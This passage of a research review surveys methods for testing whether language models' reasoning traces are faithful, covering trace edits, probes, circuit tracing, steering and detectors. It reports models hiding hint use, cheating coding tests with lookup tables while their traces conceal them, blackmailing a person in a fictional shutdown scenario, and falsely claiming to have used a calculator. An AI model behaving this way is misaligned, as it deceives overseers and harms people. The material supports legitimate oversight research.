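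The first section's other two requirements are completeness and necessity. A trace is complete if, once it is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer. A trace can meet any one of the three requirements without the others. The tube calculation is sufficient, since it ends in 58, but it isn't necessary if the model would have answered 58 anyway.

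Editing every trace many times during training would be too slow, so Jia and colleagues estimate completeness and necessity from gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in one quantity would affect another. For each token t they calculate

gₜ = ‖∂L/∂eₜ‖

where eₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and L is a score that rises as the model finds its own answer less likely. A large gₜ means that the answer is sensitive to that token. They then add up the values for the question, the trace and the answer. If the totals are 2, 6 and 2, the trace's share is 0.6, which is the measure of necessity. The question's share is 0.2, and a lower value there suggests a more complete trace. One weakness is that a longer trace can get a larger share just by having more tokens.

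Jia and colleagues checked the measures on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. Another measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the trace, ranked the two models in the opposite order. This is a weak test, because a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time.

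### Training with the framework

*CRoS* reports that rewarding a model whenever an edit to its trace changes its answer makes its reasoning worse. When the reward depended on cuts, models wrote less informative traces that often failed to derive the answer, so the final answer was closer to a guess and easier to change. When the reward depended on inserted mistakes, models explored less and corrected themselves less often.

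Jia and colleagues kept the reward unchanged but changed how reinforcement learning updates the model's weights. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the update. Another, Update Mask, prevents the answer from drawing directly on the question during the update calculation. They tested these and two other methods on two tasks, and only CoT Gradient on a third.

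In the first task, a small model did arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, it learned to follow the hint but seldom mentioned it. All four methods made it mention the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

The second task was to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing tests that the model could see. The models learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs in a lookup table, and their programs passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. After ordinary training, the trace almost never revealed the table. Three of the four methods made the table appear in the trace much more often, but the models still cheated. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a trace as open if it contained the table's code. In their printed example, the traces that meet this standard introduce the table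 as a "corrected version" of the program.

In the third task, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics without hints and then tested with wrong hints. CoT Gradient did not reduce its accuracy or make it less likely to follow the hints. But when the model followed a hint, about 90% of its traces mentioned the hint with CoT Gradient, while with ordinary training they mentioned it less and less often. This is the most encouraging of the three results because the training included no hints.

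### Which sentences matter most

Cutting a trace short can miss steps that affect the answer only through what the model writes next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model continue instead. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They discarded continuations from the second group that began with a sentence of similar meaning, then compared the two groups' final answers.

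In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and led it to the correct answer. That sentence sharply increased the chance of a correct answer, but not when the model was forced to answer immediately after it, since the model had not yet done the conversion.

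By this method, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer most, and calculations had less influence. When the researchers forced an immediate answer instead, calculations had the most influence. Both results make sense, because a plan determines which calculations follow, but only the calculations produce the number. The main analysis covered only 20 traces from one model, on ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

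### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, from September 2026, compares each step's measured effect with its apparent importance to a reader. The readers were language models. The researchers generated 50 continuations from each point in a trace and calculated the step's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the chance of reaching the trace's final answer from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is the chance after the model adds step a. In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected an error in its own work. The first time, it wrote that there might be a mistake in the problem setup, and its chances did not change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

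Only 1.8% of steps in the main test, which used Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, changed the chance by more than ten points. The judges had to pick out these steps from the text. Random guessing would score about 0.02, and because the measured effects are noisy, even a judge that knew the true effects would score only about 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that upper limit. Judges trained on the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a right one.

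The judges' task was harder than recognising the steps of an argument, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the text doesn't show. If a model always writes "36 tubes" and always answers 58, that step has zero advantage, even if the model could not reach 58 without it. The researchers make the same point about a step in a logic problem. A judge's low score therefore suggests that reading a trace is a poor way to find the steps with a high advantage, but it doesn't show that the trace misdescribes the reasoning.

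The same distinction matters for another of their results. When thinking was turned on, the share of traces with a good chance of a correct answer from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but the chance at the first step already includes the benefit of the reasoning the model writes afterwards.

They also added a cue to 100 questions about moral disputes. At least one step made a real difference to the answer in 58% of traces without the cue and 15% of traces with it. In many traces, even the steps that mentioned the cue had no effect. A model can therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the hint even when its answer was settled before it wrote the trace.

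### Edits that the model would not write

An inserted sentence may have little effect because it doesn't fit the rest of the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a fictional office where a model learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. The researchers then had the model generate many next sentences and chose ones with the same kinds of meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. Tests with artificial edits can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its trace.

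*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that all of them recovered from some of the errors inserted into the written reasoning. Only DeepSeek-R1 did not lose a meaningful amount of accuracy.

A model can repair a mistake in the trace openly or silently. After the incorrect line "Three racks hold 38 tubes", it might write "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36", which shows that it was using the trace. It might instead continue with "After 7 break, 29 are left", as if the mistake weren't there. Both continuations lead to the answer 58, so the original test doesn't distinguish them.

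In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) classified Gemma-2-9B's responses to a mistake on school mathematics problems as silent corrections (94.5%), open corrections (1.6%) or following the mistake (3.9%). Silent and open corrections are hard to tell apart reliably. Across all their tasks, silent corrections made up between 4% and 89% of the responses that did not follow the mistake, depending on the judge's instructions.

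Silent repair may be mostly a reaction to artificial edits. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for it in unedited traces and found it only on problems the model had probably seen in training.

Another weakness of editing a finished trace is that many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 58", which a model can copy, as Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins*. When Garcia corrupted the last third of such traces, the accuracy of a small Qwen model fell by 76 points. With only the answer line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just four points. The final steps had seemed important mainly because they contained the answer. Larger models copied much less often. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, a 32-billion-parameter model followed that line only about 1% of the time.

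### Steps with a backup

A model may give the same answer after a supporting step is deleted because another step also supports it. Suppose the trace also calculates the volume of solution a second way, by subtracting the 14 ml in the broken tubes from the 72 ml in three racks to get 58 ml. If either calculation is deleted, the model can still read 58 from the other. Deleting one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though deleting both might change the answer. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle such cases.

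The model may also restate a deleted step later in the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the trace until the idea no longer appeared. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Plans were harder to remove and had more influence. This method handles a step that returns in similar words, but it would miss the second tube calculation, which reaches the same result by a different route.

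### When the task requires a trace

If a task is too long for a model to complete in one pass through its layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. Many researchers therefore expect reasoning traces to be more reliable on such tasks than on easy sums, where the model can reach the answer without using the steps it writes.

Most of the evidence from editing the steps fits this view. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended more on the written steps for harder sums and in less capable models, and Zhai and colleagues found that models needed a larger share of their steps on harder problems. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, traces for difficult contest problems almost always contained at least one step that made a real difference to the answer, while traces for school problems often had none.

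In the most direct test, Jia and Mu inserted wrong numbers into Gemma's correct solutions and let the model continue. It followed the mistake in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on a harder set of long arithmetic expressions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 12% and 78%. The size of the inserted error had little effect.

Their broader comparisons are less convincing. Among MMLU subjects, Gemma followed mistakes most often on "global facts" (53.7%), where there is usually little to calculate. It probably relied on the false statement because it couldn't reliably recall the fact, so following a mistake doesn't prove that a task requires written steps. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 followed mistakes only 16.8% of the time on a set of hard reasoning tasks, although it originally solved only 20.2% of them. Reasoning models may depend on their traces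 and still resist an inserted mistake, because training leads them to check their work. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters.

The argument also applies only to the part of the answer that the model can't produce without writing. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may rely on its trace and also use reasoning that it doesn't write down. In the Langmuir example, the unwritten reasoning could be recognising the law.

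A hint can also influence the steps themselves. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, along with longer and longer portions of these traces. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually over many sentences, so the answers depended on the written reasoning, but the hint had shaped that reasoning throughout. In the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint, which suggests that the model was less likely to recheck its own steps.

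## What do a model's internal activations show about its stated reasoning?

Editing a trace can show that an answer depends on the text, but not what the model computed between one written word and the next. To study that computation, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces for each token. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, could include closed models such as GPT-5.4 because they only deleted sentences from traces.

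A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, researchers might record the activations just before a model starts reasoning about each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then train a probe to predict the model's eventual answers. If the probe also does well on new questions, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote anything.

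In circuit tracing, researchers try to follow a model's computation directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, built from 30 million "features", to imitate part of Claude. Many of these features become active for a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated or suppressed others and drew a diagram of the strongest links. The diagram describes the second network, so they tested whether it also held for Claude by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

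When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram of its internal features showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed Claude's answer to Sacramento, which shows that Claude had used an intermediate step it never wrote down.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

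Claude's developers did not program a method of addition into it. Models learn their own strategies during training, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains. When Claude added 36 and 59, the diagram showed two paths running side by side:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
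2. The other path found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these give the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But the diagram showed the two paths instead, even when the researchers traced the answer within the same conversation. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process.

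An experiment on a different prompt supports the researchers' account of the last digit. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when Claude filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year was 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, Claude wrote 1998.

The addition example is weaker evidence about reasoning traces than it may seem, because Claude gave its explanation after a one-word answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. If Claude had written out the column addition before answering, it might have used the carried 1 from its own text.

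The explanation a model gives after answering can also be partly right. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before it answered, although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which it had also represented internally.

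### Steps performed, made up and worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three calculations in which Claude wrote steps before its final answer. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote that the square root of 64 is 8. The diagram showed it computing this from the 64. When the researchers added a suggested final answer to the prompt and varied it, Claude sometimes second-guessed itself but always arrived at 8.

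In the second case, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The diagram showed no sign of a real calculation. Claude may still have done some computation that the method missed, such as favouring values near 1 or −1, which are the most common for cosines.

The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Claude's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, although the true value is about 0.76. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude wrote steps that led to the new one.

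The third case shows in detail how a hint can produce the steps that appear to justify it. A hint test would have shown only that Claude's answer followed the hint and that its stated reasoning left the hint out. But circuit tracing could not explain why Claude used the user's answer, because the method copies the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, without tracing what caused it.

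These cases show that each kind of step can occur, but not how often. The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even the diagrams for those cases cover only a small part of the computation. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find in the three calculations, which they would not have when auditing an unfamiliar trace.

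### Reading an answer partway through the trace

Probes need far fewer resources to run than circuit tracing, so researchers can apply them to thousands of long traces. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for "performative" reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, and on the much harder GPQA Diamond.

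Researchers tried to predict each model's final answer in three ways from the part of the trace written so far. They used a probe, forced the model to answer immediately, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the trace so far had reached a final answer.

The best probe predicted R1's final answer 88.0% of the time on MMLU and 67.8% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over all positions in the trace. The figure for GPT-OSS on GPQA Diamond was 50.7%. Guessing would score about 28%. A simpler probe that saw only one token at a time reached 31.9% on MMLU, so the best probe had to combine information from many tokens. A probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, which suggests the best probe was not learning to answer the questions by itself.

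On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and Gemini improved. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, so on the hard questions Gemini's accuracy from the text improved almost as fast as the probe's accuracy from the activations. The gap between benchmarks was much smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

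One MMLU question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same.

Probe accuracy also differed by model size. On MMLU, it averaged 55.4% for the smallest distilled version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 73.4% for the one with 32 billion. As in the tests that cut traces short, the more capable models seemed to need less of their written reasoning on easy questions.

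Much of the text was also unnecessary for getting the answer right. When R1 stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident and gave the probe's answer, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and used half as many tokens.

Boppana and colleagues also report that changes of direction, such as "wait" or a sudden realisation, occurred "almost exclusively" in traces where the model's confidence shifted, but their counts show a weaker pattern. In R1's MMLU traces, these changes made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. They are therefore a sign of real uncertainty, but R1 also wrote them when the probe detected none. Nor did they reliably come just before or after shifts in confidence.

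### Decisions before the first word

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model decides to use a tool, such as a weather service, before it starts to reason. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Some requests needed a tool, and others lacked a suitable tool or the necessary details.

They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model used a tool than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Just before the first word of the trace, AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dipped at about 5% of the way through the trace and was close to 1 by the end.

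In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar test on five small models without a built-in thinking mode. They placed the probe at the colon after "Let's think step by step". It scored at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

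Cox and colleagues point out that answers were easier to predict on tasks where written steps helped less. Their results broadly support this, with some exceptions. Steps raised average accuracy by similar amounts on the sports task (about nine points) and the logic task (about ten), yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from steps (24 points) and also had the highest probe score.

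A probe can succeed by finding information that the model does not use. In the tool experiment, a request with no suitable tool differs from one with an obvious match, and a probe might detect this difference rather than the model's decision. On easy questions, the model's final answer is usually correct, so a probe that predicts it may only show that the activations encode the correct option, not that the model has already chosen it. In the Langmuir example, a probe might find the law in the model's activations even if the model derived the formula from the reciprocals.

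The trace can also record a real change in the answer the model favours. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which R1 first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. The difference between the versions came up in the trace at step 38, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer.

Cox and colleagues found something similar when they replaced traces. The models didn't need a trace to answer the anachronism questions, since their early answers were almost perfectly predictable, but a misleading trace still changed more than half of the answers in every model.

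Wrong answers rarely seem fixed from the start. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* studied mathematics problems that small Qwen3 models got wrong, by resampling the text rather than reading activations. The model was likely to reach its wrong answer from the first step onwards in 1% to 3% of cases with thinking off and 12.4% with thinking on.

### Changing the activations

Boppana and colleagues only read activations, so their probes cannot show what caused an answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues also changed them, a technique known as steering. For the tool experiment, the calculation is

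v = (average activation before using a tool) − (average activation before not using one)

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, h′ the changed one and α the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards using a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. The table shows how often the strongest push reversed the decision, with 100 requests for each figure.

| Model and requests | Stopped using a tool | Started using a tool |
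|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

An equally large push in an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, reversed none of the decisions. This is good evidence that the original direction affects tool use. Cox and colleagues compared their pushes with random ones of the same size. Strong random pushes also changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if they reduced a model to guessing. Pushes along the probe's direction always changed more, especially in the larger models. In a reasoning model, however, neither kind of push had much effect.

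After steering, the models often wrote reasons for the new decision. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. It normally replied that it could not play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user might want the volume function and set the volume to 100. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, one model justified its altered answer to a sports question by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the models stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

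These results show that a model can write a trace that rationalises a decision the reasoning did not produce. They are weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason, because the researchers kept changing the activations while the models wrote. Cox and colleagues changed activations only after the trace began, while Esakkiraja and colleagues changed them both before and after it began. The changes could therefore have worked by altering the reasoning as it developed.

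One of their results suggests that this happened. The strongest push made Qwen3-4B start using a tool in 62% of When2Call requests with thinking on, but only 29% with thinking off. If the model had already decided before the trace, thinking should have made little difference. A better test would change the activations only before the model writes its first word.

### Detecting unfaithful traces

If faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave different patterns in the activations, a detector could flag suspect traces without planted hints or edits. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, introduced a detector called VERITAS. It follows how internal states change through the layers and over the course of a trace:

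1. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates which words each internal state makes the model more likely to write later.
2. The researchers compare faithful and unfaithful traces on the same question and find the words most associated with the faithful ones, such as "provided" and "assess".
3. For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the states match these words at each layer and in each fifth of the trace.
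4. A simple classifier uses the strength of these matches, and how they change, to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. The activations come from Qwen3-4B.

| Traces | Language model as judge | Probe on the last token | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (hints) | 58.1% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
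| AQuA (algebra) | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 60.6% | 56.1% | 71.9% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 57.1% | 55.9% | 76.8% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 64.1% |

VERITAS did best in every row, but it was least accurate on the biomedical questions, the only science set. The judge was a small model with seven billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that VERITAS would beat a strong judge. When the researchers trained VERITAS on one of the lower four sets and tested it on another, it kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy. That reduces an average of about 72% to about 64%, a loss of over a third of its lead over guessing.

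The faithfulness labels came from two sources. BonaFide contains 1,016 traces that followed a misleading hint, and a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. By this standard, 87.5% were unfaithful. For the other four sets, experts read and labelled the traces over several rounds. They agreed closely with one another, but they could not see the model's computation, so their labels record whether a trace looked faithful to an expert. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using this kind of human judgement.

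Wang and colleagues also took most of the activations from models that had not written the traces. The BonaFide traces came from ten models and the others from four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers fed each finished trace to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded their activations without changing them. VERITAS may have learned to recognise features of the text, such as whether it refers to the hint, better than a small judge does. But it has no access to anything the original model computed and left out of the trace. In the Langmuir example, Qwen3-4B would receive the same text whether the original model had recognised the law or derived it.

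## Is the stated derivation of a scientific answer the one the model used?

A model can recall a formula and still write a sound derivation of it, as the Langmuir example in the first section showed. Researchers can try to separate recall from derivation by changing the law, the data or the variable names so that the remembered formula no longer fits or the model no longer recognises the problem.

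### Textbook equations and new ones

Shojaee and colleagues built their benchmark, LLM-SRBench, because many tests of formula recovery use textbook equations, which a model may have memorized. When a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, proposed formulas for 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, its error fell sharply within the first few rounds. They took this as a sign of memorization, because a search that learns from the data would normally improve more gradually.

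LLM-SRBench contains 239 problems. For 111 of them, Shojaee and colleagues rearranged a Feynman equation to solve for a different variable, as one could rewrite Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², as r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 are synthetic and combine familiar terms with invented ones. In chemistry, for example, the rate of a reaction might include the usual decay term −kA and an invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

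Llama's error fell much less sharply on these problems. The systems in the study also did worse on rearranged equations than on original ones of the same complexity, so the length of the equations doesn't explain the difference. Memory is a likely cause, but rearranging an equation may also make it harder in other ways, such as by adding a square root. The conventional program PySR has no memorized physics equations to draw on, so running it on both sets would show how much of the gap remains without recall.

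The best system in these early tests found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations, or 35 of 111. Shojaee and colleagues also report a best result of 28.1% on the synthetic problems, but that score covers only the 25 problems from materials science. Across all four fields, the best system found the right form for about 13.5% of the synthetic problems.

Models given a description but no data found at most 7.2% of the rearranged equations. This is weak evidence of how common recall is, because the researchers had already removed rearranged problems that a language model could solve without data.

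### The best results in 2026

Newer systems fit the data much better, but they still rarely find the true form of the synthetic equations. KeplerAgent, introduced in *Think like a Scientist* (2026), has the highest published symbolic accuracy found for the rearranged equations, and HarnessSR, described in *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), has the highest for the synthetic ones. The best numerical fits come from *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026), which uses a language model to guide PySR, and *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a separately trained network to estimate how closely a proposed formula resembles the true one.

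| Problems | What counts as success | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged | Right form | 42.3% (best of three runs) | *Think like a Scientist* |
| Synthetic | Right form | 12.7% | *Learning to Design SR Solvers* |
| Rearranged | Fit within 10% | 80.2% | Ling and colleagues |
| Synthetic | Fit within 1%, ignoring the worst 5% of points | 68% to 100%, depending on the field | Huang and colleagues |

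Average fit across the four synthetic fields rose from 48% in August, for the system in *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), to 86% in October, for L2G-SR. On the physics problems, 89% of L2G-SR's formulas fitted within 1%, but turning its formulas into the true ones would still take edits averaging about a quarter of the true formula's size.

PySR found the right form for 37.8% of the rearranged equations without any language model, so KeplerAgent's lead is small. The scores for the synthetic problems also depend on the judge. GPT-4o judged the early results, and GPT-OSS-120B judged HarnessSR's. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge and reports single-digit symbolic accuracy for the methods it tested. The difference between 13.5% and 12.7% therefore can't be used to measure progress. All the systems in the table used small or older language models, so the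 results don't show what the strongest models could do.

### Hiding the names

Researchers can also keep the equation but hide what its variables represent. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 26 scientific equations. Two models found all 26 when the prompt gave the variables' full names, and every model did much worse with abstract names. But names can help without triggering recall of a finished formula, because a model that knows a variable is a pressure can use general knowledge about how gases behave.

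An exact answer alone is also weak evidence that a model recalled it. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly and treats this as a sign of memory, although a model could also derive a simple equation exactly.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) measured recall directly by asking 14 models to write the published formula for each of 118 tasks, given only the names of the inputs and output. Eleven of the formulas were recalled by all 14 models, and 46 were recalled by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44.1% of the formulas.

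The models also tried to find altered laws that contained structure missing from the published formulas. They recovered the published form 92% of the time on tasks where every model had recalled it and 61% of the time on tasks where none had. But they found the full altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they could recall the published one. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form but none found the full altered law.

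Memory therefore seems to help with the familiar part of a law but not with the new part. The 61% also suggests that models can reach a published formula without being able to recite it. It doesn't rule out memory, since a model can recognise a law from data even if it didn't recognise it from the variable names.

### Laws named in the notes

Sharlin and Josephson had their models write notes in a scratchpad, partly to reveal when the models recognised a known law. Given planetary data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o proposed Kepler's law in the first round and named it in their justification, probably because the same table appears on Wikipedia. The researchers moved Kepler's law to a supplement with other easily recognised laws, including Hubble's law, which relates a galaxy's speed to its distance, and Bode's law, which describes the spacing of the planets.

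On the adsorption data, the language models named Langmuir's law and two alternatives, the Freundlich and BET equations. They never linked the raw numbers to a particular law, so Sharlin and Josephson think they had probably not memorised the data. But they could plainly recall the formulas. On the harder isobutane data, GPT-4o wrote that the curve levelled off, named Langmuir's law and then added two Langmuir terms together. Its notes describe a mixture of recall and inference from the data, and it may have reached its answer that way.

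A note that names a law is good evidence that the model recognised it, but the lack of a name is much weaker evidence that it didn't, since models often leave known influences out of their traces. Sharlin and Josephson suggest a better safeguard, which is to test a model on a law published after its training data ended.

### Altered adsorption data

An experimenter could also keep the label "adsorption" and generate the data from a different formula, y = 3x²/(2 + x²). At x = 1, 2, 4 and 10, this gives y = 1, 2, 2.67 and 2.94. The curve still climbs and levels off near 3, so it resembles Langmuir's law, y = c₁x/(c₂ + x). The best fit of that law, about y = 3.66x/(1.92 + x), has a normalised error of 0.06 and gives 1.25 at x = 1 instead of the measured 1.

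Taking reciprocals shows the difference. If Langmuir's law were true, 1/y plotted against 1/x would give a straight line. The points are now (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.375) and (0.1, 0.34), and they lie on a curve. Plotting 1/y against 1/x² does give a straight line:

1/y = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/x²)

A model that relies on recall will propose the textbook law, while one that derives its formula from the data will propose a different one. The reasoning trace has to be checked separately, because either answer can come with a true or false account of how the model reached it.

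| Model's answer and trace | What this suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Langmuir's law, with a claim that 1/y against 1/x is a straight line | The derivation is false, and the model probably recalled the law | Whether the label or the shape of the curve prompted the recall |
| Langmuir's law, with a statement that the label suggested it | The trace is probably faithful, although the answer is wrong | Whether the model also used the data |
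| The true formula, with the 1/x² derivation | The data influenced the answer | Whether the model used the derivation it wrote |
| A different formula that levels off | The model did not simply repeat Langmuir's law | Whether it recalled another law or made a mistake in a derivation |

A single wrong answer could also come from a careless derivation, so the experimenter should repeat the test without the label. Suppose a model proposes Langmuir's law in 30 of 50 runs with the label and in 5 of 50 without it. The label then probably caused about 25 of the 30 wrong answers. If the traces in those runs cite only the data as the basis for the answer, they omit a known influence, as in a hint test.

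A model could also reach the true formula without deriving it, by recalling the Hill equation, which has the same form and describes how molecules bind to proteins. An invented formula with no name would be a stricter test. The slope edit from the first section would also work. If the slope is changed from 2/3 to 1, a model that uses its written derivation should answer y = 3x²/(3 + x²).

Even a model that passes all these tests might not derive Langmuir's law from data that really follow it. The remembered formula fits those data perfectly, so the model can answer without looking further, which it can't do with the altered data. NewtonBench's altered laws have the same limitation as evidence about how models reach familiar laws.

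### Removing steps from medical answers

In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty tested whether models need each step they write. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning, showed the model the rest and asked for the answer again. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answers to 486 medical exam questions only 1.7% of the time. In one case, Claude diagnosed cholesterol crystals blocking small blood vessels in a man who had kidney damage, mottled skin on his feet and a high count of certain white blood cells two weeks after a heart procedure. The researchers ask whether Claude would still make this diagnosis without the sentence about the white blood cells, and say that such a removal almost never changes its answers.

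The table shows how often removing a sentence changed the answer for some of the 16 leading models in the study. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Model | School mathematics | Medicine | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 64.6% | – |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 88.7% | 73.2% | 66.9% |
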